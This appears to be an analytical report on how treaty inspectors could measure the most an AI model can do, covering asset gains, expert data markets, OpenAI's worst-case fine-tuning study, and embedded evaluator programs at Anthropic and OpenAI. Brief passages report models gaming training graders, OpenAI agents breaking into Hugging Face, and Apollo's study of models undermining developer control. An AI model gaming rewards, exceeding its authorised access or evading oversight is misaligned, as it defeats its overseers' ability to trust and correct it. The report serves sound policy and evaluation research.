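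Inspectors can study inference gain by running the model at several budgets and looking at the trend, but they can't extrapolate the effect of a secret this way, because they have no smaller amount of it to test. A secret may also help against only a few targets. For example, an undisclosed flaw in one type of router might not help the model break into 99 practice networks but give it immediate access to the hundredth. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national security authorities on tests that include restricted assets. They warn that the results would be hard to generalise, because such assets have so little in common.

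### Can special data be worth a thousandfold increase in compute?

Goemans and colleagues think asset gains could be large. They cite Davidson and colleagues for the claim that specialised data can improve performance as much as multiplying pre-training compute by 1,000, but the evidence in that paper is weaker. Its closest example is the data cleaning described earlier, which alone improved mathematics performance as much as multiplying compute by more than 67, and reached more than 2,000 only with majority voting. The model, Minerva, was trained on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers that still had their mathematical notation, which standard cleaning often removes. A version with 8 billion parameters beat an ordinary model with 540 billion on two hard mathematics benchmarks.

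A gain of 1,000 remains possible, because 67 is only a lower bound. The same fitted curve that produced some implausibly high estimates put the gain from the data alone at 1,700 on one of the hard benchmarks, 67 on the other, and 5 on two easier ones. But the gain came from preparing scientific papers more carefully, and those are not classified files. The example shows how much skill in preparing data can matter, but not what secret data would add.

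Another of their examples, WebGPT, shows what ordinary human work can add. It was a version of GPT-3 that learned from about 6,200 human demonstrations to answer questions with a web browser. Using eight times as many demonstrations helped more than increasing the model from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, which corresponds to a gain of about 13.

### How expert knowledge gets into a model

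Experts write tasks, grade answers and help build the settings in which models train. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes Alice Chiao, an emergency physician employed through Mercor, which recruits professionals for AI developers. Chiao questions a model about situations from her own practice, sometimes as a patient would and sometimes as a doctor. Mercor's experts grade the answers against a rubric, which they write after consulting others in their field. Developers use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning.

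For tasks that involve action, the model needs a training environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a practice network. Each task in it consists of an instruction and a grader. Barber and Denain questioned 18 people for Epoch AI, all at AI laboratories or companies that build environments. Their most common concern was that models find ways to score well without doing the task, and it takes many rounds of revision to stop them.

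A task must also be the right difficulty for the model. Reinforcement learning needs failures as well as successes, because common methods compare attempts at the same task. Several people Barber and Denain consulted wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Developers therefore want tasks of graded difficulty, so that the harder ones become learnable as the model improves. The owner's experts can build such a series over months, using what they know about earlier versions. Inspectors would have to spend part of their visit finding out which tasks suit the model.

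A program can replace some of this expert work on tasks where it can check the answers, including many intrusion tasks. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small model learned programming from a larger model's solutions. Its score rose from 7.5% to 21.5% when nobody checked the solutions, and to 38.2% when a program verified them.

Inspectors need experts even to measure a model without training it. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, represent a test question's power to distinguish between models as

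d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z),

where θ is the question's difficulty, c the capability of leading models, and z the extent to which the question has leaked or developers have trained for it. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches capability. As models improve, only harder questions remain informative, and fewer people can write them. Esposito and Zhang conclude that the cost of keeping a test useful rises faster and faster, though this follows from their assumption about how the cost of harder questions grows.

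### What developers pay for expert data

Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About 91% of that, or roughly $560 million, came from companies that build foundation models. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. Gold quotes an estimate of at least $17 billion for the whole industry, from the data firm PitchBook, but it is unclear whether this means annual sales.

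Spending by individual developers is harder to establish. Barber and Denain cite a 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year, which doesn't mean that it did. For comparison, they cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026. The table shows typical prices, mostly from their interviews. The price of a website copy comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies.

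| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One training task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A contract with one supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

At $2,000 per task, the top of the usual range, 1,000 tasks would cost an inspector $2 million. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate of about $2,400 in compute for each task during training, which would add $2.4 million. An international agency could probably afford this. Supervising the experts may be harder, because the people Barber and Denain consulted found it easier to recruit experts than to control the quality of their work, which included checking whether they were secretly using language models to do it.

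A rival state's laboratories can often buy the same data as the owner's laboratories. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that American suppliers sell Chinese laboratories roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data, including some of the same products that Anthropic and OpenAI buy. Forbes' *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* gives a similar annual figure for the six largest Chinese laboratories, citing industry sources. A developer can pay four or five times as much for exclusive rights, but according to ChinaTalk, the supplier can still use what it learned to build a similar product for a competitor. The trade may grow, since Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to attract Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

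Commercial data therefore probably explains little of the gap between the United States and China, unless the US government restricts its sale. Developers' own records are harder for a rival to obtain. Barber and Denain report that labs are building more environments in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential, and that some companies can turn user data into training tasks.

### OpenAI's search for the worst case

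Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous targeted training could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and computer intrusion. They wanted to know what a skilled adversary could do with a compute budget in the millions of dollars.

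They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to solve problems from public, internal and machine-written datasets. For intrusion, they trained it on 264 exercises from security competitions and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

The biology scores rose substantially on many tests. But the trained model did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of OpenAI's internal biology benchmarks, and it was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and adding the browser. An inspector could achieve much of the same improvement with a browser and a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

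Training barely helped with intrusion. Scores on the professional exercises rose by less than the margin of error. On simulated networks, every model failed without hints. Supervised fine-tuning, a more elaborate scaffold and other methods added no more than four points. The model often failed because it managed its time badly or misused its tools, and training on intrusion exercises did little to correct this. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the "High" risk level in either field.

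These results suggest that an owner with excellent training methods can't always add much. Wallace and colleagues also found that halving the amount of some biological data in pre-training had no clear effect on biology scores, so more ordinary data may not help much either. But OpenAI had an interest in a low result because it wanted to release the model, and the model is now well behind the frontier. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the maximum because their datasets were small and incomplete. The intrusion data, for instance, included no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws, which an intelligence agency might have. The study therefore shows what a company could achieve without a state's restricted assets, but it doesn't measure how much those assets would add.

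It also shows how much expert work a good test requires. For one biology benchmark, specialists with doctorates wrote down laboratory procedures they had used that could not be found online. OpenAI kept 52 of more than 100 submissions, and 12 experts then took the test to provide a human score for comparison.

### Why a rival state may hold back what it knows

A rival state might know as many undisclosed software flaws as the owner and employ equally good weapons scientists. Its inspectors could then in principle produce a similar asset gain, but they would probably have to use their state's secrets on the owner's computers. No state has tried this, so the consequences can only be inferred.

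Suppose the inspectors train the model on 20 intrusion methods that their intelligence service has kept secret. If the owner can read the training data, it learns all 20. It can then repair its own networks and use the methods against other states. Encryption might hide the data, but an owner who kept a copy of the trained model could still prompt it for the methods it had learned. A rubric is just as sensitive, because a rubric for a question about weapons has to contain the right answer. The owner could even infer from the choice of tests which techniques the inspectors already understand.

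The owner can use its own secrets at home without exposing them, so two states with identical assets would still get different results from the same model. In the formula P(m, r_I), the inspector's resources include only what it is willing to expose. Suppose public data gets the model into 42 practice networks and secret methods would get it into 54. Inspectors who use only public data will find no violation of the limit of 50. If they use the secret methods, they can prove the violation but may not be able to use those methods again. They might compromise by using older secrets that are already losing their value.

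A rival with frontier laboratories could also run the experiment itself, by fine-tuning one of its own models on its own secret data and measuring the improvement. It could use the result to estimate D, the most that the owner could add, without revealing anything to the owner. But the estimate would come from a different model and different secret data, and the rival couldn't publish its evidence if the owner disputed the result.

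### Which inspectors can make up the shortage?

All three kinds of inspector could buy commercial data and hire experts. A state without frontier laboratories may have few restricted assets, but it could buy from a company such as Mercor, which already sells to banks as well as AI developers and whose experts earn up to hundreds of dollars an hour. Such a state could obtain reasonable training data for a few million dollars, but it would still need people who know how to use the data.

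An international agency could build a collection of environments and reuse them, as SemiAnalysis reports developers do. It would have to keep them confidential, because leaked questions have less value under Esposito and Zhang's formula. But member states would be reluctant to share their secrets with the agency, because its staff would come from many countries, possibly including the one that owns the model.

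Only a rival state with its own frontier laboratories and classified data has much chance of estimating the asset gain independently, and it would probably have to do so at home. The other two would depend on the owner to supply restricted data under guard, or would have to report what the model can do without that data.

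## How much time, staff and compute do outside evaluators get?

An inspector that buys data and hires experts also needs enough time with the model to use them. Outside evaluators have usually had a few days with a company's model. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work inside the companies for longer, which is the closest existing parallel to a resident team of inspectors.

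### A few days before release

Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers, had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, about four times as long as these evaluators had.

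In 2026, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days to assess GPT-6 Astra before its release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit and then received only four. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

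Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators given three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or rerun failed tests. Evaluators can prepare general tools in advance, but they can't fit a scaffold to the model until they have access to it. A developer can shorten this work by sharing what it knows. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the model's raw reasoning, a "railfree" version of the model and a setup guide for its Codex harness. A rival's inspectors would need similar help but would have less reason to trust it.

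Longer evaluations also require more supervision from the developer's employees and may delay the release. Charnock and colleagues add that a model can change so much in the 20 business days before release that the evaluators test a different version from the one the public gets.

Testing just before release may also be too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A state might never release its most capable model, so a treaty that tied inspections to releases could miss it.

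### Six METR staff at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands.

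Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

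METR's access is the highest of three planned tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio started in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Such a review can expose weak reasoning or missing tests, but it doesn't let the reviewer try to elicit more from the model.

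Anthropic invited METR in, and METR doesn't build competing models, yet Anthropic still withholds information that would help someone copy its work, including the architecture. This suggests that a state that owns a model would show a rival state much less.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table summarises the terms, based on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and OpenAI's announcement, which the newsletter thezvi quotes at length.

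| Organisation | Task | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, saved versions from training, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Saved versions of the model and records from that one run; a second assessment still under negotiation |
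| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected tests |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to help monitor and debug training | Researchers inside OpenAI, who report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's team can put in about 500 working days over the four months. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That is at most 18 working days on site between them. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An inspector therefore can't assume that AI agents will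 make up for a small staff.

Most of Apollo's work at OpenAI concerns alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) rather than the most a model can do, but some of its access would also be useful for elicitation. Apollo can query versions of a model saved at different points in training, and see the records of reinforcement learning with the rewards the model received, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a report by TechCrunch. Treaty inspectors with the same access could measure how the model's success at intrusion had risen during training, and whether it was still rising when training stopped. They could also learn from the records whether the owner had trained the model on intrusion at all. If it hadn't, the model might still be easy to improve considerably.

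This would give the inspectors evidence for D, the most the owner could add to their result, without requiring them to run the training. But the evidence would cover only the owner's existing methods and data, and the owner could choose which runs to show them.

### Does the access match what OpenAI promised?

Transluce, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, calls its access "not comparable" to that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors can't see Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work, and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, another assessor, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

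Some of the criticism comes from people who worked on the arrangements. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI fired, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wants to retreat from quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, says he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access during his last week at the company.

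OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

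The reply explains why OpenAI might start with a limited trial, but Apollo's access still isn't like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, was saying that OpenAI had treated the task as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo may therefore not be able to reach a firm conclusion, even with six people and four months.

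A phrase such as "employee-like access" left OpenAI free to decide the details later, and treaty negotiators could learn from this. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo only on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risk or intellectual property protection. It agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, but a state could describe almost anything about a military model as a security risk.

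Restrictions on publication could hinder inspectors even when they have good access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Inspectors under similar rules might get a model to break into more networks than the treaty allows but be unable to show other states the evidence.

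### Who pays for the computing power?

OpenAI will pay for the compute Transluce uses, though Transluce accepts no fee. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies either, but it can use their products without paying for all the compute it uses. NPR quotes METR's disclosure that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. An evaluator's budget is therefore a poor guide to how much testing it can do, because that depends heavily on how much compute the developer agrees to provide.

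Even a small state could afford to give a small team of evaluators as many tokens as the developer's researchers use. OpenAI's researchers use about $600 worth of AI tokens a day each, and some use more than $7,000 worth, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. At those rates, a team of six would use between about $310,000 and $3.7 million worth in four months.

Outside evaluators would struggle to match the company's experiments. OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026, or $52 million a day. That covers all its research, so only part of it goes into post-training any one model. But OpenAI's engineers can also use the results of past experiments when they work on a new model, while an outside team has only what it has learned elsewhere and what the company chooses to tell it.

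Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces the largest sum so far for outside evaluation. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Together that is at least $400 million a year, or about 2% of OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026. Even if spent entirely on compute, $400 million would not cover one post-training run as expensive as Grok 4's training, which cost an estimated $500 million.

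Outside evaluators' funding also raises doubts about their independence. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly, although it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. A rival state would not have this conflict, because it could pay for its own inspectors, but an international agency might have it if the state that owns the model were one of its main funders.

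### When the weights are public

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot. These tests are the closest cases so far to one state testing another's models. CAISI didn't need China's permission, because both developers publish the weights of many of their models.

Published weights remove most of the restrictions that Apollo and Transluce accepted. A foreign agency can keep the model indefinitely, choose its own staff and fine-tune the model on its own computers. It can also use secret data without showing the data to the owner. Cursor's extensive further training of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 shows how much an American organisation can do with a foreign model's published weights.

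An agency with Cursor's resources could come close to the owner's result on a public model, or exceed it, but it would still lack the owner's private data and scaffolds. The owner could also have a stronger, unpublished version, and models of that kind would matter most in an agreement. Tests of public weights therefore give a state's inspectors good practice and show how a rival's models respond to training, but they reveal little about what an owner would allow during an inspection of a closed model.

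### What would change between rival states?

Access to staff would probably become much narrower. OpenAI already reviews Transluce's staff for security risks and conflicts of interest. A state would examine a rival's inspectors for links to intelligence services, and might reject the people who know most about computer intrusion because they learned it in those services. Its own engineers could face prosecution for saying too much, so even those approved to speak with inspectors might offer little beyond prepared answers. Working on site would then be much less valuable, because employees would be less likely to point out what the inspectors had overlooked.

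A state that owns a model would also have more to fear from long visits than a company does. A company can ask evaluators to redact a report, but a state can't stop a rival's inspectors from telling their own government what they saw. It would have to withhold sensitive material from the start or keep the visit short. On the other hand, a state that doesn't plan to release its model has no launch date to meet, which would remove some of the time pressure in company evaluations. A treaty could set a minimum number of days, and the owner would have no commercial reason to shorten it.

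Even an inspector that could afford plenty of compute might have trouble using it. If the inspectors used the owner's chips, the owner would control how many runs they could make and might be able to monitor those runs. If they brought their own chips, the owner would worry about hidden equipment that could copy the weights. Outside evaluators of company models seldom face this problem so severely, because they generally trust the developer's machines enough to work on them.

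A rival state with frontier laboratories would have some advantages over METR or Apollo. It could send dozens of experienced engineers, pay them for years and have them practise on its own models between visits. It would also have more bargaining power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators, who depend on them for access and have no legal right to it. A rival could insist on the same access to the owner's models that it granted to its own. An owner that cut a visit from 20 days to four could expect the rival to do the same.

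A neutral state without frontier models couldn't threaten to do that. An international agency couldn't either, unless its members had agreed in advance on what would happen when an owner refused access. Much like today's evaluators, both would depend on the owner's goodwill for their terms. More money would do little to change that, although it would let them make better use of the days of access they got.

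## Is the gap between owner and inspector widening?

Researchers would have to measure the gap repeatedly to tell whether it is widening. Each year, an owner and an outsider would both improve the same model, and their results would be compared in one unit, such as compute-equivalent gain. Existing comparisons don't form such a series because their setups differ too much. METR's 2024 experiment started from OpenAI's finished GPT-4, PostTrainBench started from small base models, and METR's 2026 comparison of scaffolds involved no training.

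The evidence about trends is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from companies. It suggests that owners are gaining resources faster than small outside evaluators. It is much less clear whether the difference in results is also growing, or whether a rival state with its own frontier laboratories is falling behind.

### How far academic tests trail the frontier

Academic papers provide several years of evidence about how outsiders test models. Gringras and Salahshoor (*Frontier Lag*, 2026) searched 112,303 records published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 18,574 papers that tested named language models on practical tasks, mostly in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. For each paper, they measured the difference between the best model it tested and the best model publicly available at the time of the test. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI),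 which combines many benchmarks into one score and sets GPT-5 at 150.

The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the frontier, about a third more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. In early 2026, the best model in a paper was still most often GPT-4o, from 2024.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, which most papers don't state. When a paper gave no test date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication. The median gap would be 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and 3.83 points if they assumed a year. Among the 746 papers with a stated test date and a usable score, the median gap was 3.52 points. The gap was positive and growing under every delay they tried.

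Many papers also leave out how the researchers ran the model. Of 524 papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21% reported whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrated how much such choices could matter by estimating the effect of nine successive downgrades on Claude Opus 4.6's score on a software benchmark. The score fell from 80.8% to an estimated 9.9%. Six of the nine steps were interpolated from other tests, and the three measured steps also involved switching to an older model, so the true effect of the settings could be quite different.

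Academic practice is weak evidence about a state inspector. Most of the measured gap is between the model that researchers tested and the best one available. In an inspection, that difference disappears if the owner hands over the right model. Poor settings would still matter, but the audit recorded only the settings that researchers disclosed, and they may have used others. Researchers may also have different aims from an inspector. A doctor may want to know how well a cheap chatbot answers patients, whereas an inspector would want to find the most a model can do, and would have money and staff to do so. Gringras and Salahshoor mention cost and publication delays as possible causes of the gap but don't estimate how much each contributes.

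### A growing lead in resources can produce a smaller gap

The difference in results also depends on how much each side gains from its resources. Suppose the owner's compute advantage grows from 100-fold to 250-fold in a year. For steady returns, the table uses the formula from the earlier example of a 100-fold advantage.

| | Owner's compute, as a multiple of the inspector's | Networks added by a tenfold increase | Gap in networks |
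|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 100 | 8 | 16 |
| This year, same returns | 250 | 8 | 19 |
| This year, returns halved | 250 | 4 | 10 |

The owner's lead in compute is the same in both of this year's cases, but the gap in results widens in one and shrinks in the other. Returns might halve because the model is already near the limit of its capabilities.

The gap might also seem to halve because the test has become too easy. If inspectors get a model to break into 97 of 100 practice networks, the owner can beat them by at most 3, even if the owner could also get the model to break into much better defended networks outside the test. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that models now reach top scores within months on tests that their designers expected to remain difficult for years. A shrinking gap on an old benchmark is therefore poor evidence that inspectors are catching up.

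### Compute

Since late 2024, reinforcement learning has grown from a small part of training to a large one. It uses chips less efficiently than pre-training because the model spends much of the time generating attempts. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5–20% of a chip's theoretical capacity, compared with 15–35% for pre-training. At the middle of each range, the same number of arithmetic operations takes twice as much chip time. An inspector repeating the owner's reinforcement learning would have to pay for that time.

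This spending can produce large gains. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came entirely from post-training. If that is right, an inspector examining the base model in 2024 would have needed a value of D (the most that the owner could add) large enough to cover all the progress up to GPT-5. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI has now fixed its problems with pre-training, so later gains may come from both pre-training and post-training.

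An inspector with money can still find chips. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta at probably less than half. But Anthropic and OpenAI are adding compute faster than the world as a whole, so an inspector would have to increase its budget quickly to keep the ratio of its compute to theirs constant.

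The cost of testing is rising for some agreements and falling for others. Epoch AI notes that harder tasks often take more steps and so more inference compute, while the cost of any fixed level of capability falls fast. AISI expects a model to need billions of tokens for intrusion tasks that take a person a week. At $60 for 50 million tokens, the upper limit in AISI's tests, a run of a billion tokens would cost $1,200. Five attempts at each of 100 such tasks would cost $600,000. If the cost of a given level of performance falls tenfold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the same tests would cost $60,000 a year later.

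A treaty limit based on a fixed set of tasks would therefore become cheaper to check over time, but inspectors who had to keep up with the most capable models would face longer tasks and higher costs. The owner's lead in compute over an international agency or a small state is probably growing. A rival with frontier laboratories already pays for large training runs and may keep up if it can get enough chips.

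### Experts and their AI assistants

AI systems do a growing share of AI researchers' work, and the owner can use its newest systems before anyone else. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February (Raj, in *AI is now building AI*). "Leads" means Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude leads or does large parts under close direction in more than 90% of the work, but it doesn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

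Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based these figures on its own internal records, such as Slack messages. The figures describe how people and AI divide the work, not how much faster the work goes.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure how quickly Anthropic is improving its models. METR had about 11 weeks, access to internal data and about 15 staff interviews. The newsletter thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence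 interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with considerable uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR also warns that the index could exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

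Employees gave much higher estimates. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

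Outsiders cannot use the models behind the acceleration. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Inspectors who rented the best public agents would have older assistants, and fewer of them. In a casual estimate quoted by thezvi, the forecaster Peter Wildeford puts companies' advantage in compute for running their own AI systems at "like 10,000x".

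Faster progress can widen the gap even if an inspector stays the same number of months behind. If an inspector's methods are six months behind the owner's and progress speeds up to 1.9 times the old pace, those six months contain as much progress as about eleven did before. This example overstates the effect on a model under inspection, because some of the progress comes from better pre-training, which neither side can add afterwards. Faster post-training could instead shrink the gap. If the owner's agents have already brought out most of what a model can do before the inspectors arrive, neither side has much left to add.

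AI assistants also let an inspector with few engineers accomplish more than it could a year ago. The best agent's score in PostTrainBench rose by almost five points between versions of the study. But it stayed far below the score of the developers' own releases, and developers can do better today than those releases show. The owner's lead in skilled labour is therefore probably still growing.

### Scaffolds and training methods

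Inspectors have their best chance of catching up with owners in scaffolding, since simple public scaffolds already do well on many tasks. If newer models depend less on custom software, an owner's scaffold engineers will give it less of an advantage. But tests of public scaffolds can't show whether owners' private ones are improving faster.

Published training methods also help inspectors. Anyone can use Khatri and colleagues' findings without paying for the experiments again. But companies keep some valuable methods secret. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drives the acceleration of its AI development "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go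 faster" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). If he is right, inspectors who rely on published research lack some important methods.

Companies with frontier laboratories seem to reach similar results anyway. In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers. The best model from the Chinese company Alibaba was 54 points behind Anthropic's, so voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time. These votes are a poor measure of skill at intrusion, but they do not suggest that a rival with frontier laboratories would be far behind in general post-training.

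An agency without its own models would have to practise on open-weight ones, which have fallen slightly further behind closed models. Stanford HAI reports that the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024.

### Proprietary data

There is less evidence about data. Commercial data gives the owner no obvious growing advantage over a rival that can buy from the same suppliers, but the owner's internal records may give it one. To monitor safety, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions its agents made in August 2026 alone. An owner could also use such records to see which training methods its agents had tried and where they had failed.

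An inspector can't buy these records, and the owner accumulates more of them as it gives more work to agents. The owner's lead in data over every kind of inspector is therefore probably growing. No one knows how much the extra data improves a model's performance, and much of it may be repetitive or irrelevant to the capability that a treaty limits.

### Time, and tests that are long enough

Some outside evaluators of company models now have months instead of days to test them, but the owner's models can change during a long visit. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae, and two of the three unreleased models finished training at around that time. A state that owns a model could similarly train a better one before inspectors finish testing the first.

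Inspectors' findings also go out of date sooner. At 1.9 times the old pace, an owner needs just over six months to make the progress that used to take a year. If a treaty permitted one inspection a year and a state's development sped up as Anthropic's has, the inspectors would have to allow for almost twice as much improvement between visits.

Longer visits don't guarantee that evaluators can finish what they planned. The website Globaia reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusions.

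Evaluators are also running out of tasks that are long enough for the best models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR treats measurements above 16 hours as less reliable. If an inspector measured a time horizon of 17 hours and the owner measured 30, they could not be confident about the size of the gap. Preparing new tasks would take a lot of expert time. Timing three people on each of 100 40-hour tasks would take 12,000 hours of skilled work, or about six years for one person.

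The owner has the same problem with standard tests, but it can also watch the model do real work every day. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development, and that doing so requires evidence from inside companies. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" for such evidence.

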